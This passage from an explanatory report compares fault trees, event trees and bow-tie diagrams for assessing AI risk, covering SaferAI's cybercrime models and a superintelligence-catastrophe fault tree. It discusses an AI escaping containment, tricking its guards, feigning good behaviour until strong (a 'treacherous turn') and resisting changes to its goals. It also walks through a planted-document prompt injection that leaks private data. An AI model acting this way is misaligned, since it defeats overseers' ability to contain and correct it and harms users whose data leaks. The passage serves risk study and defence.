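The other way to join the trees is the bow-tie diagram, which shows the causes of one central event on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards appear on the lines that connect them.

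Nobody knows exactly who invented the bow-tie. According to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, people believe it grew out of the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and was first called the "butterfly diagram". David Gill of the British chemical company ICI probably developed the method and gave it its present name late in that decade. The bow-tie was attractive partly because it can put the main findings of a long safety report on one page, where they are easier to use from day to day.

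In the data-leak bow-tie, the leak is at the centre. The misread instruction, the misleading web page and the open log file are on the left, each joined to the leak by a line. The permission check and the human reviewer are on the first two lines, and the diagram makes it easy to see that the log file's line has no safeguard. Detection and stopping are on the right, between the leak and the two bad outcomes. Each complete path from left to right is one scenario.

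A bow-tie can be useful without gates or probabilities. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers deal with the risks of AI agents, used one as an interview exercise. Each developer chose a risk they had tried to reduce, wrote it in the middle, and added its causes and consequences. The interviewer then asked which controls the developer had applied, what made them difficult, and what the team gave up to use them.

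The narrow middle of the bow-tie can also hide the fact that the cause of the central event can strongly affect what happens afterwards. BSEE notes that the chance of sealing an oil well may depend on what the crew was doing when the trouble began, since that determines what is in the way of the valves. Similarly, a leak through an AI agent and a leak through an open log file may differ greatly in how easily the company can detect them.

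### What each tree does better

Paté-Cornell (1984) wrote *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* partly because people sometimes treated the two as equivalent. Fault trees set out relationships among events, while event trees set out sequences of events linked by conditional probabilities. Paté-Cornell thought that event trees could, at least in theory, better handle logical, temporal or physical continuity, and that fault trees were most powerful for identifying and simplifying failure scenarios. Whether to use one or both could depend on the system, such as a dam or a nuclear reactor.

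The data-leak example fits this comparison fairly well. The fault tree showed the unprotected log file but not the order of events. The event tree includes that order, so a late response can lead to a different outcome from an early one. But it starts with the leak, so an analyst who had only the event tree might never think about the log file.

Together, the trees can show which causes lead to which harms. Suppose the company detects 90% of leaks through the agent, because it keeps a copy of every email the agent sends, but only 46% of leaks through the log file. The average is still 0.7, so the event tree for leaks in general doesn't change. Running each route through the event tree separately gives:

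| Route | Leaks per month | Chance of detection | Misuse per month | Share of leaks | Share of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 0.000057 | 55% | 28% |
| Log file | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 0.000147 | 45% | 72% |

The log file causes less than half the leaks but almost three-quarters of the misuse. This affects the company's choice between removing the file and halving the permission check's failure rate. Removing the file would prevent 45% of leaks and 72% of misuse, while improving the check would prevent 27% of leaks and 14% of misuse. An analyst who used only the fault tree, or a single event tree for the average leak, would miss the wider gap in misuse.

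### The trouble with success branches

Joining the trees creates a technical problem. The fault tree for the data leak contained only failures, which AND and OR gates can combine. A path through an event tree also contains successes. For a detected leak that the company fails to stop and someone misuses, the logic is

NOT D · S · X

where D is a failure to detect the leak, S is a failure to stop it and X is misuse. Minimal cut sets contain only things that go wrong, so there is no place in them for NOT D. The common shortcut is to leave it out, which treats the success as certain.

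In a reactor, this usually does little harm. If a system fails once in a thousand times, leaving out its success means multiplying by 1 instead of 0.999. In the data-leak example, the analyst would be leaving out a factor of 0.7. Applying the shortcut to all five paths, and counting "not misused" as a success too, gives these shares:

| Outcome | Correct share | With successes left out |
|---|---|---|
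| Contained | 0.63 | 1 |
| Exposed only | 0.185 | 0.4 |
| Misused | 0.185 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1.6 |

The shortcut produces 1.6 outcomes for every leak, although each leak can have only one. It overstates misuse by only 8% but more than doubles exposure without misuse, so the two no longer look equally likely. Andrews and Dunnett warn that such errors distort comparisons between risks and could misdirect safety spending. In their gas-leak example, where each component had a 5% chance of failing, the usual method was wrong by 10.7% to 23.4% for the outcomes that involved a success.

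Shared parts also make some combinations of success and failure impossible. If the company has detected a leak, the login system must have been working, so an outage can't be the reason it failed to stop the leak. *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models* (Knudsen, Smith and Calley, 2022) explains that standard software compares the two lists of cut sets and deletes any failure combination that would contradict a success on the same path. This removes the impossible cases but still leaves out the success probabilities. In the paper's small test model, where every basic event had a probability of 0.3, the usual method gave a total of 0.944 accidents a year, compared with the exact answer of 0.710.

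It was hard to tell how much this matters in a full-sized model, because nobody could calculate the exact answer for comparison. In *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA), Epstein and Rauzy calculated it for a large nuclear industry model with 181 accident sequences. They found that the usual method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. They cautioned against drawing definite conclusions from one model, but thought the result was enough to "ring the alarm bell".

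Epstein and Rauzy also describe an opposite error, which makes the total too low. Large models have too many cut sets to list, so software discards the least likely ones. Suppose it keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each, and discards a million that are each a hundred times less likely. Together, the discarded cut sets carry ten times as much risk as the ones it keeps. An analyst who sees only the final total can't tell whether it is too high because of the missing successes or too low because of the discarded cut sets.

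Epstein and Rauzy used binary decision diagrams to get their exact answers, as did Andrews and Dunnett. These diagrams take the basic events one at a time and split into two branches, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't, until the outcome is settled. Each path includes what did not happen as well as what did, so no two paths overlap and adding their probabilities gives an exact total. But the diagrams can need enormous amounts of computer memory.

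An event tree for an AI risk is likely to be small enough to calculate exactly, with success probabilities included, by hand or in a spreadsheet. The danger is adopting software and habits from industries where failures are rare. A simple check is whether the shares of all the outcomes, including the harmless ones, add up to exactly one.

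## The case for putting a probability on every branch

A real company could replace most of the invented probabilities in the data-leak example by counting its own errors and alarms for a few months. Nobody can collect such counts for an event like a criminal group using AI to sabotage a power station, so those probabilities have to come largely from experts' judgment. Some researchers still want a probability on every branch for such events.

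One of the most detailed attempts to make the case for putting a probability on every branch comes from three December 2025 papers by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Touzet and colleagues make the general argument. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime. The argument is much older in engineering. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), Paté-Cornell restates it four decades after comparing fault trees with event trees.

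### What numbers add to a tree

Paté-Cornell's clearest example is a study of anaesthesia. About one operation in 10,000 led to death or brain damage because of an anaesthetic accident, and the people who started the study were worried about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol. The analysts worked forward from initiating events such as a disconnected oxygen tube. They used statistics where they had them and the judgment of doctors and nurses where they didn't. Drugs and alcohol turned out to contribute little. Most of the risk that came from the anaesthetists lay in ordinary distraction and lack of competence, and the model gave an estimate of what each remedy would achieve:

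| Measure | Estimated reduction in risk to the patient |
|---|---|
| Formal recertification of anaesthetists | 23–29% |
| Regular training on a simulator | 16% |
| Better supervision of trainee doctors | 14% |
| Limits on time on duty | 6% |

With the percentages, a hospital can weigh each of the four options against its cost and choose between them, which it could not do if it knew only that all four would "help".

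Paté-Cornell also thinks that verbal assessments tend to miss dependence between failures. An analyst can label each of two safeguard failures "unlikely" without asking whether one makes the other more likely, but has to consider this when multiplying probabilities along a path.

Numbers can be useful before an accident has happened. Paté-Cornell and a colleague studied the roughly 25,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the space shuttle. They estimated that tile failure would destroy about one mission in a thousand, a tenth of the total risk, and mapped the tiles that mattered most. They also considered a better attachment for the insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank, to keep pieces from breaking off and hitting the tiles. One reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", meaning missions already lost to tile failure. NASA did not improve the attachment,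 and in 2003 a piece of the insulation struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, whose crew died on re-entry. One accident can't confirm a figure of one in a thousand, and someone who prefers maps without figures could cite this case too. But the reviewer's standard would have ruled out any analysis until tile failure had already destroyed a shuttle.

Another argument for using numbers is that they make disagreement visible. Two experts can agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime while one expects 20% more damage and the other ten times as much. Murray and colleagues add that people can notice when a number turns out to be wrong. Almost any result would fit a forecast of "significantly more" damage, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise and the yearly figures hardly move, its makers have to find out why.

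Finally, a regulator can compare an estimated probability with the level of risk that society tolerates. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a limit set in advance.

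Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign the code to model systemic risks, but it does not say that the models must contain probabilities. The risks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The measure asks for state-of-the-art methods but names none, and "state of the art" is hard to define in this field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and finds that emerging practice often departs from established risk management. A company could probably satisfy the measure with a careful diagram and no figures.

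### SaferAI's six steps

The first step in SaferAI's method is to choose scenarios. For cybercrime, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack into about 560 possibilities. It dropped those that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to change much with AI, and favoured the kinds of attack that have been common in the past. The nine it settled on range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The team measured all harm in dollars, even harm that isn't mainly financial.

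The next step is to break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate. Smaller parts are easier to think about and show where the risk comes from. But Murray and colleagues point out that breaking a scenario down too far reduces accuracy, because an expert who judges a whole stage of an attack can allow for routes that nobody has written down.

In the third step, the team estimates the risk without AI from incident reports, industry statistics and case studies. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so an expert reviews every baseline. To test this review, the team once replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones and made up reasons for them, without telling the reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and concerned attacks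 without AI, for which there is at least some evidence to check the estimates against.

The fourth step is to choose a measure of AI capability. SaferAI uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each a set of 40 computer security tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate how the risk would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase over the baseline is called the uplift. In the sixth, a computer combines all the estimates and their uncertainty into a distribution for the total risk.

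### Four factors and a product

The parts of each scenario are the same four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. The expected harm in a year is their product:

Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The third factor is the chance that an attacker completes every step of an attack, of which there are at most fourteen in SaferAI's models. It is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, as for any path through an event tree. Failure at any step ends the attack, so only one path through this tree leads to harm. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. Where an attacker has several ways to complete a step, the team puts a small fault tree under it, with an OR gate if the attacker can try them all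 or a "CHOICE" gate if picking one rules out the others.

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that an attempt has four steps with conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and that a success does $200,000 of damage. The chance of success is 0.05, so there are 100 successes a year and the expected harm is $20 million. Now suppose that AI attracts more groups, speeds them up a little, raises the second step from 0.4 to 0.6, and slightly increases the damage. These figures are invented too:

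| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $59.4 million | 2.97 | |

The harm almost triples, although no factor rises by more than 50%. Neither a benchmark score nor a study of a single step would show this.

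The last column divides the uplift among the factors using SaferAI's method. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the sum of all four logarithms. A defender could conclude from these shares that discouraging new attackers deserves as much attention as stopping their attempts.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Nobody knows these values exactly, so SaferAI's experts give a range as well as a best guess, and the team fits a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities such as damage, it uses one whose mean is

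mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, b the highest and m the most likely. The mean can be far from the best guess. If damage could be anything from $10,000 to $1 million and is most likely to be $50,000, the mean is about $202,000, four times the most likely value. Somebody who multiplied only the best guesses would miss most of the expected harm.

The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for every factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. An analyst can then say, for example, "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Murray and colleagues think a regulator could use statements in this form.

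In each run, the computer takes all its values from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged and another thinks it will double each of them. The first expert's answers imply that the harm will stay the same, and the second's imply that it will rise sixteenfold, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. If the computer picked an expert afresh for each factor, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5. Mixing the answers would lower the estimate and describe a moderate outcome that neither expert expects.

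The simulation leaves out uncertainty about how bad an exceptionally bad year might be, because experts give ranges only for the average harm. Murray and colleagues say the simulation therefore probably understates the total where rare disasters account for much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

The calculation also treats the four factors as independent once the AI's capability is fixed. More criminals would presumably join in if attacks succeeded more often, but the model does not link the two. In a discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modellers explain that each such link would require more numbers from experts who already have too many to provide.

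### Asking nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Each expert estimated ten factors (counting each step separately) at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range, and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop, where experienced forecasters questioned them, and made a second round of estimates alone. This is a version of the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds to let people learn from each other without simply following the most vocal participant. The process took weeks or months for a single scenario.

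Nobody knows the right answers, so the team could not score the experts for accuracy. Instead, it ran a weaker test of whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was far from the group's average. A sensible person might be expected to become less sure on finding that eight colleagues disagree. The team measured the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the average, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together and 0 that they were unrelated. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. The expert with the lowest score was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it, though that expert may have been right and the group wrong.

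Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave AI-assisted attackers a value one third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. With only nine experts, a couple of answers like these can affect the result.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't go above 1, while there is no obvious limit on how many people might take up cybercrime.

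Other researchers have asked larger groups broader questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how much harm each type of AI risk would do over five years. However, an estimate for a whole risk does not show which step accounts for it or where a safeguard would help.

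Cybercrime is also an easier subject than most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, while experts on biological weapons must reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

### Asking an AI model instead

The nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, far more than the team could get from people. People estimated the ransomware scenario, and SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the other eight. The team prompted the model to answer as five cybersecurity experts, each with an invented background, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, so the team could compare its estimates with those from people.

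The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If two quantities are each 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of its correct value, even if every probability is correct. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

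The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, more likely because one model simulated all five than because they had found the right answer. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, even though the prompt described it as able to do everything the weaker one could.

They did better on some other tests. When the team described AI models of known ability by their scores on one benchmark and then on the other, the uplift estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. So the method is fairly consistent, though it could still be inaccurate.

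### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the biggest increase was for phishing by amateurs. In all nine, the expected harm was higher with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task than with the October 2025 AI. The largest contributor among the four factors varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require equipment that attackers lack.

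The harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reason was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline for some factors had a long tail of high values, which the simulated experts often replaced with a narrower, more even range.

The damage example shows how much difference this can make. With a range of $10,000 to $1 million and a most likely value of $50,000, the mean was $202,000. If an estimator thinks AI changes nothing and keeps the most likely value at $50,000, but gives a maximum of $100,000, the mean falls to about $52,000. Expected damage drops by three-quarters even though nobody has said that AI reduces it. At least part of the drop in the two scenarios is therefore probably due to the estimator rather than to a change in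 crime.

The nine models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, unhindered by safeguards. Murray and colleagues thought this reasonable because determined people could get past most safeguards at the time, and they suggest adding a factor for access later. Until that factor is added, the models can help a company decide how to defend its network, but an AI developer can't use them to estimate how much its own safeguards reduce risk.

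The team offers the exact numbers as a starting point for criticism and does not recommend using them to make decisions. It thinks comparisons, such as which steps AI helps with most, are more trustworthy than totals.

### False precision

A figure like 0.075 looks like a measurement even when somebody guessed it. Touzet and colleagues favour using numbers but warn that people give them too much weight, especially when they seem precise. They also describe the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which does not accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. Its engineers have to show by measurement and testing that the boat will stay watertight.

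The usual reply is that an analyst who leaves out the probability is still guessing. A company that releases an AI model has decided that the risk is small enough, and if it never says how small, nobody can dispute its estimate. Reactor engineers had the same doubts in the 1970s. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an adviser to the *Reactor Safety Study* asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study drew heavy criticism, but critics could name the data and assumptions they objected to, and later studies could correct them. Touzet and colleagues also propose that analysts publish a family of risk curves, so that readers can see how far the experts disagree.

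This reply is good for some purposes but weak for others. SaferAI's numbers have already helped expose disagreement, by showing that people and an AI model largely agree about the chance that each step succeeds but differ enormously about how many attackers there will be and how much damage they will do. This pattern would not have been visible if the risk had been rated "high" in every report.

When a regulator compares the total with a tolerated level, the limit may fall between two estimates that are ten times apart. The regulator then has to decide which estimate to believe, and the calculation doesn't help. SaferAI has no total to compare, because Murray and colleagues could estimate the scenarios only by making them so specific that all nine together cover only part of cybercrime.

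If every estimate were too low by the same proportion, the ranking of the factors would stay the same. But the simulated experts underestimated quantities and came close on probabilities, which can change the ranking. In the example with four factors, if an estimator expects AI to raise the number of groups from 100 to 110 instead of 150 and gets everything else right, the share of the uplift due to new attackers drops from 37% to 12%, and the share due to a better chance of success rises from 37% to 52%. A defender would conclude that stopping attempts matters about four times as much as discouraging attackers, when the two matter equally.

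### Can an AI model estimate the risk of AI?

SaferAI's method of using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models is quite circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the estimates, and its own score on Cybench set the level that counted as the best current AI, so the team was in effect asking the model how much it would help a criminal.

A model's estimate of the danger posed by AI could be accurate, just as people can estimate the danger posed by other people, but it is hard to check. SaferAI judges the simulated experts mainly by how closely their estimates match those of human experts, which nobody has checked against events. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the model learned about cybercrime from what such experts have written. Where the two disagree, as they do on total risk, we can't yet tell which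 is closer to the truth. The simulated experts doubted that an AI that does well on contest-style security tasks would be much use in a real attack, and they may have been right.

Specialists are divided about using simulated experts. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues wrote up, some participants worried that the method is new and has little evidence behind it. There was also strong interest in testing it, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, and their time is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which focuses on evaluating simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios matched human ones only moderately and leaned positive. Jackson and colleagues mention ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, but it has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

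The estimates need to be tested against evidence that is not itself a guess by people or models. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions in advance for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. One of their models also implies that a certain kind of real-world ransomware attack will become so much more common once AI can solve all of BountyBench that the firms tracking such attacks will notice. Even if they do, AI and crime will both have changed in the meantime, so it will be hard to show that one caused the other.

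## The case for using trees as maps without precise numbers

SaferAI's team trusts the comparisons in its models more than the totals. Other researchers go further and would leave precise figures off the tree, at least at first. They think most of the benefit comes from drawing it, because the analyst has to work out which failures must happen together, what early signs to watch for and where someone could intervene.

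*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) partly supports this view. It recommends risk assessment techniques to companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people at a wide range of mental tasks. Koessler and Schuett selected ten techniques from more than 100 that they found in an international standard and in the practice of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They favoured qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so hard to quantify, though they thought companies should at least try. They left out plain fault trees and event trees, which they thought too simple on their own because the trees reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to linear chains of yes-or-no events. They did recommend the bow-tie, largely because it concentrates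 on safeguards.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

An older example shows how much a tree can do without numbers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. Their example of recent progress was a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they chose the scenario that dominated discussion at the time. In that scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version makes a more intelligent one, until a superintelligence has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world. The top of the tree looks like this:

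- **A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe** (AND)
  - A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity (AND)
    - Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence at all
    - Somebody creates a seed AI
    - Containment fails
  - The superintelligence acts unsafely (AND)
    - People fail to make its goals safe
    - It does not make its own goals safe
    - Nothing deters it from acting unsafely

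Every gate here is an AND gate, so preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe. If nobody builds a seed AI, or its self-improvement stalls early, no superintelligence emerges. If containment holds, an AI with terrible goals still can't take over. An AI that does take over causes no catastrophe if its makers gave it safe goals or it arrives at them by itself. Even an AI with unsafe goals might hold back if something could deter it, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nothing could deter an AI with so large an advantage.

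The AND gates also set a limit on the total:

P(catastrophe) ≤ the smallest of P₁, P₂, …, P₆

where P₁ to P₆ are the chances of the six conditions. This is true whether or not the conditions are independent. Anyone who could show that one of them has at most a 1% chance would have shown the same for the whole catastrophe, without estimating the other five.

Further down the tree, an OR gate under "Somebody creates a seed AI" joins AI of a new design, a computer emulation of a whole human brain, and anything else. The new designs are divided into four kinds. To prevent a seed AI, people would have to block all of these routes. The brain emulation route is easier to block because it needs all three of its steps: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Somebody watching for early signs could follow whichever step is furthest behind.

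### Where people could intervene

Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the tree with arrows borrowed from influence diagrams, which show how a decision changes the chances of later events.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creating a seed AI; building a superintelligence with no containment | Secret projects and other countries' projects may escape review |
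| Confining the AI | Escape from containment | The AI may trick the people guarding it |
| Using other AIs to restrain it | Escape from containment | The other AIs must be both willing and able |
| Enhancing human abilities | A slow takeoff, in which people have time to react | Enhanced people might build unsafe AI themselves |
| Encouraging safety research | People's attempts to make the AI's goals safe | Funders must know which research lowers the risk |

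One intervention can have several arrows because it may work better at some points in the tree than at others. For instance, review boards might have more influence over AI modelled partly on the brain than over AI that emerges from networks already in use, because the brain-based kind could need large dedicated projects.

The five interventions act on only three of the six conditions: creating a seed AI, containment, and people's attempts to make its goals safe. Barrett and Baum meant the interventions as illustrations, so the gaps don't prove that nothing can be done about the other three. But the tree makes the gaps easy to see, and a reader might ask whether anybody is working on deterrence, one of the conditions that no intervention addresses.

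The tree omits probabilities because many were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. The paper lists quantifying the tree as an important task for later, to be done carefully.

### Getting the gates right first

It makes sense to settle a tree's structure before its numbers, because the structure itself can be uncertain. One part of Barrett and Baum's tree covers measures that developers could build into a seed AI: making sure its goals end up safe, keeping its goals stable, leaving it open to correction, and anything else that might help. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". It should be an AND gate if one measure is enough, because safety then fails only when all four fail, and an OR gate if all four are necessary, because a single failure is then enough.

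Suppose each measure has an independent 0.2 chance of failing. The two gates give

AND: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016

OR: 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

If four independent events each have an estimated probability of 0.2, joining them with an AND gate gives 0.0016, while an OR gate gives about 0.59, almost 370 times as much. Experts could learn more from one good argument about which gate is right than from months of refining the 0.2. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the tree both ways, perhaps with a probability for each version.

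Drawing the gates can also expose mistakes. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they explain that the AI has to take off *and* then escape containment. "And" seems right, since either kind of measure could keep the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If each kind of measure failed half the time, independently of the other, "or" would give a 75% chance of failure and "and" would give 25%.

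### Two experts on one tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the top of the tree to analyze an argument between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It found that three of their disagreements each matched one of the six conditions.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people could recognise bad values in an AI that was still less intelligent than humans. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought such an AI would reveal its bad values before it learned to lie convincingly. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people will notice the problem while the AI is easier to contain, so containment is less likely to fail.

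Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom pointed out that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in. Goertzel discussed the reply that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things, and human values may be one of them. The difficulty of giving an AI human values affects the chance that people fail to make its goals safe.

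The last disagreement was about whether an AI would improve its own goals. Bostrom expected it to protect its existing goals, since a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the original ones. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, which could resemble ours.

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, which makes the chance of catastrophe the product of the three in dispute. They offered their own estimates only as illustrations. Suppose instead that a pessimist puts each of those three at 0.9 and an optimist puts each at 0.3, both invented figures. Their totals are 0.73 and 0.027, a 27-fold gap, although they differ by only a factor of three on each condition. If they settled one question, the gap would shrink to a factor of nine. Baum and colleagues also found that the best strength of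 confinement depends on the balance between the first two disagreements, so the two experts might reasonably want different safeguards.

The tree doesn't quite fit the third disagreement because it has no branch for an AI that starts out with safe goals and later changes them. If superintelligent minds converge on the same values, an AI that starts with good values could drift toward worse ones, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. But under the AND gate, the catastrophe can't happen once people have made the AI's goals safe.

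### Broad bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, calling for numbers but only very rough ones.

Their method traces hazards in both directions. An assessor might use an event tree to work forward from an AI agent that can add outside documents to its store of knowledge. Somebody plants a document with hidden instructions, the agent later retrieves it, and private data go to a stranger. The assessor might also use a fault tree to work backward from the manipulation of a whole society, asking what an AI would need to achieve it, such as a detailed understanding of human psychology.

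The assessor then places each scenario in a likelihood band. Most bands cover a factor of ten, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10". There are also six levels of severity. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of likelihood band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate the likelihood, the assessor can break a scenario into steps. In their simplest example there are three:

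P(harm) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(H | M)

where C means that the AI has the capability, M that somebody misuses it, and H that the misuse causes the harm.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that reads books aloud, and worries that fraudsters will use it to imitate people's voices and steal more than $10 million within a year. The company puts the chance that the model can imitate a voice convincingly at 0.9, the chance that fraudsters then use it at 0.8, and the chance that they steal that much at 0.06. These figures are invented. The product is

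0.9 × 0.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.043

This falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which gives a risk level of 4 at the lowest severity. A second assessor who halved the last two figures would get 0.011, which is in the same band and gives the same risk level.

The bands work less well if the assessors know only the band for each step. The first two steps would then be between 0.1 and 1, and the third between 0.01 and 0.1, so the product could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1 and the risk level anything from 2 to 4. Each further step would widen the range by another factor of ten, so for a long chain the assessors have to choose a likely value within each band.

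Wisakanto and colleagues admit that people are bad at telling one very low probability from another and may rely too much on the examples printed beside each probability band. They still argue that rough estimates with written reasons are a better basis for decisions than calling a scenario "plausible".

The final risk level can also hide the difference that Kaplan and Garrick worried about. A chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of at least 700 deaths gets a 6, and so does a chance of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million of at least 500 million deaths. But the method also produces a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, which keeps the two separate.

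### Different dangers need safeguards in different places

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps six dangers without using probabilities. Each danger has a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence, and Chin considers where along it safeguards could go. "Upstream" safeguards act early in the path, often on the AI itself, and "downstream" ones act later.

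| Danger | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Main place for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | A model that can help make them | Somebody releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death | Both ends |
| Cyberattack | A model with hacking skills | Somebody carries out an attack | Damage to vital services | Both ends |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It makes weapons and drones | Human extinction | Upstream |
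| Gradual loss of control | AI that is good at many jobs | AI displaces human workers | People lose their autonomy | Downstream |
| Environmental damage | Energy-hungry data centres | Use of high-carbon energy rises | Environmental harm | Both ends |
| International conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | War | Diplomacy |

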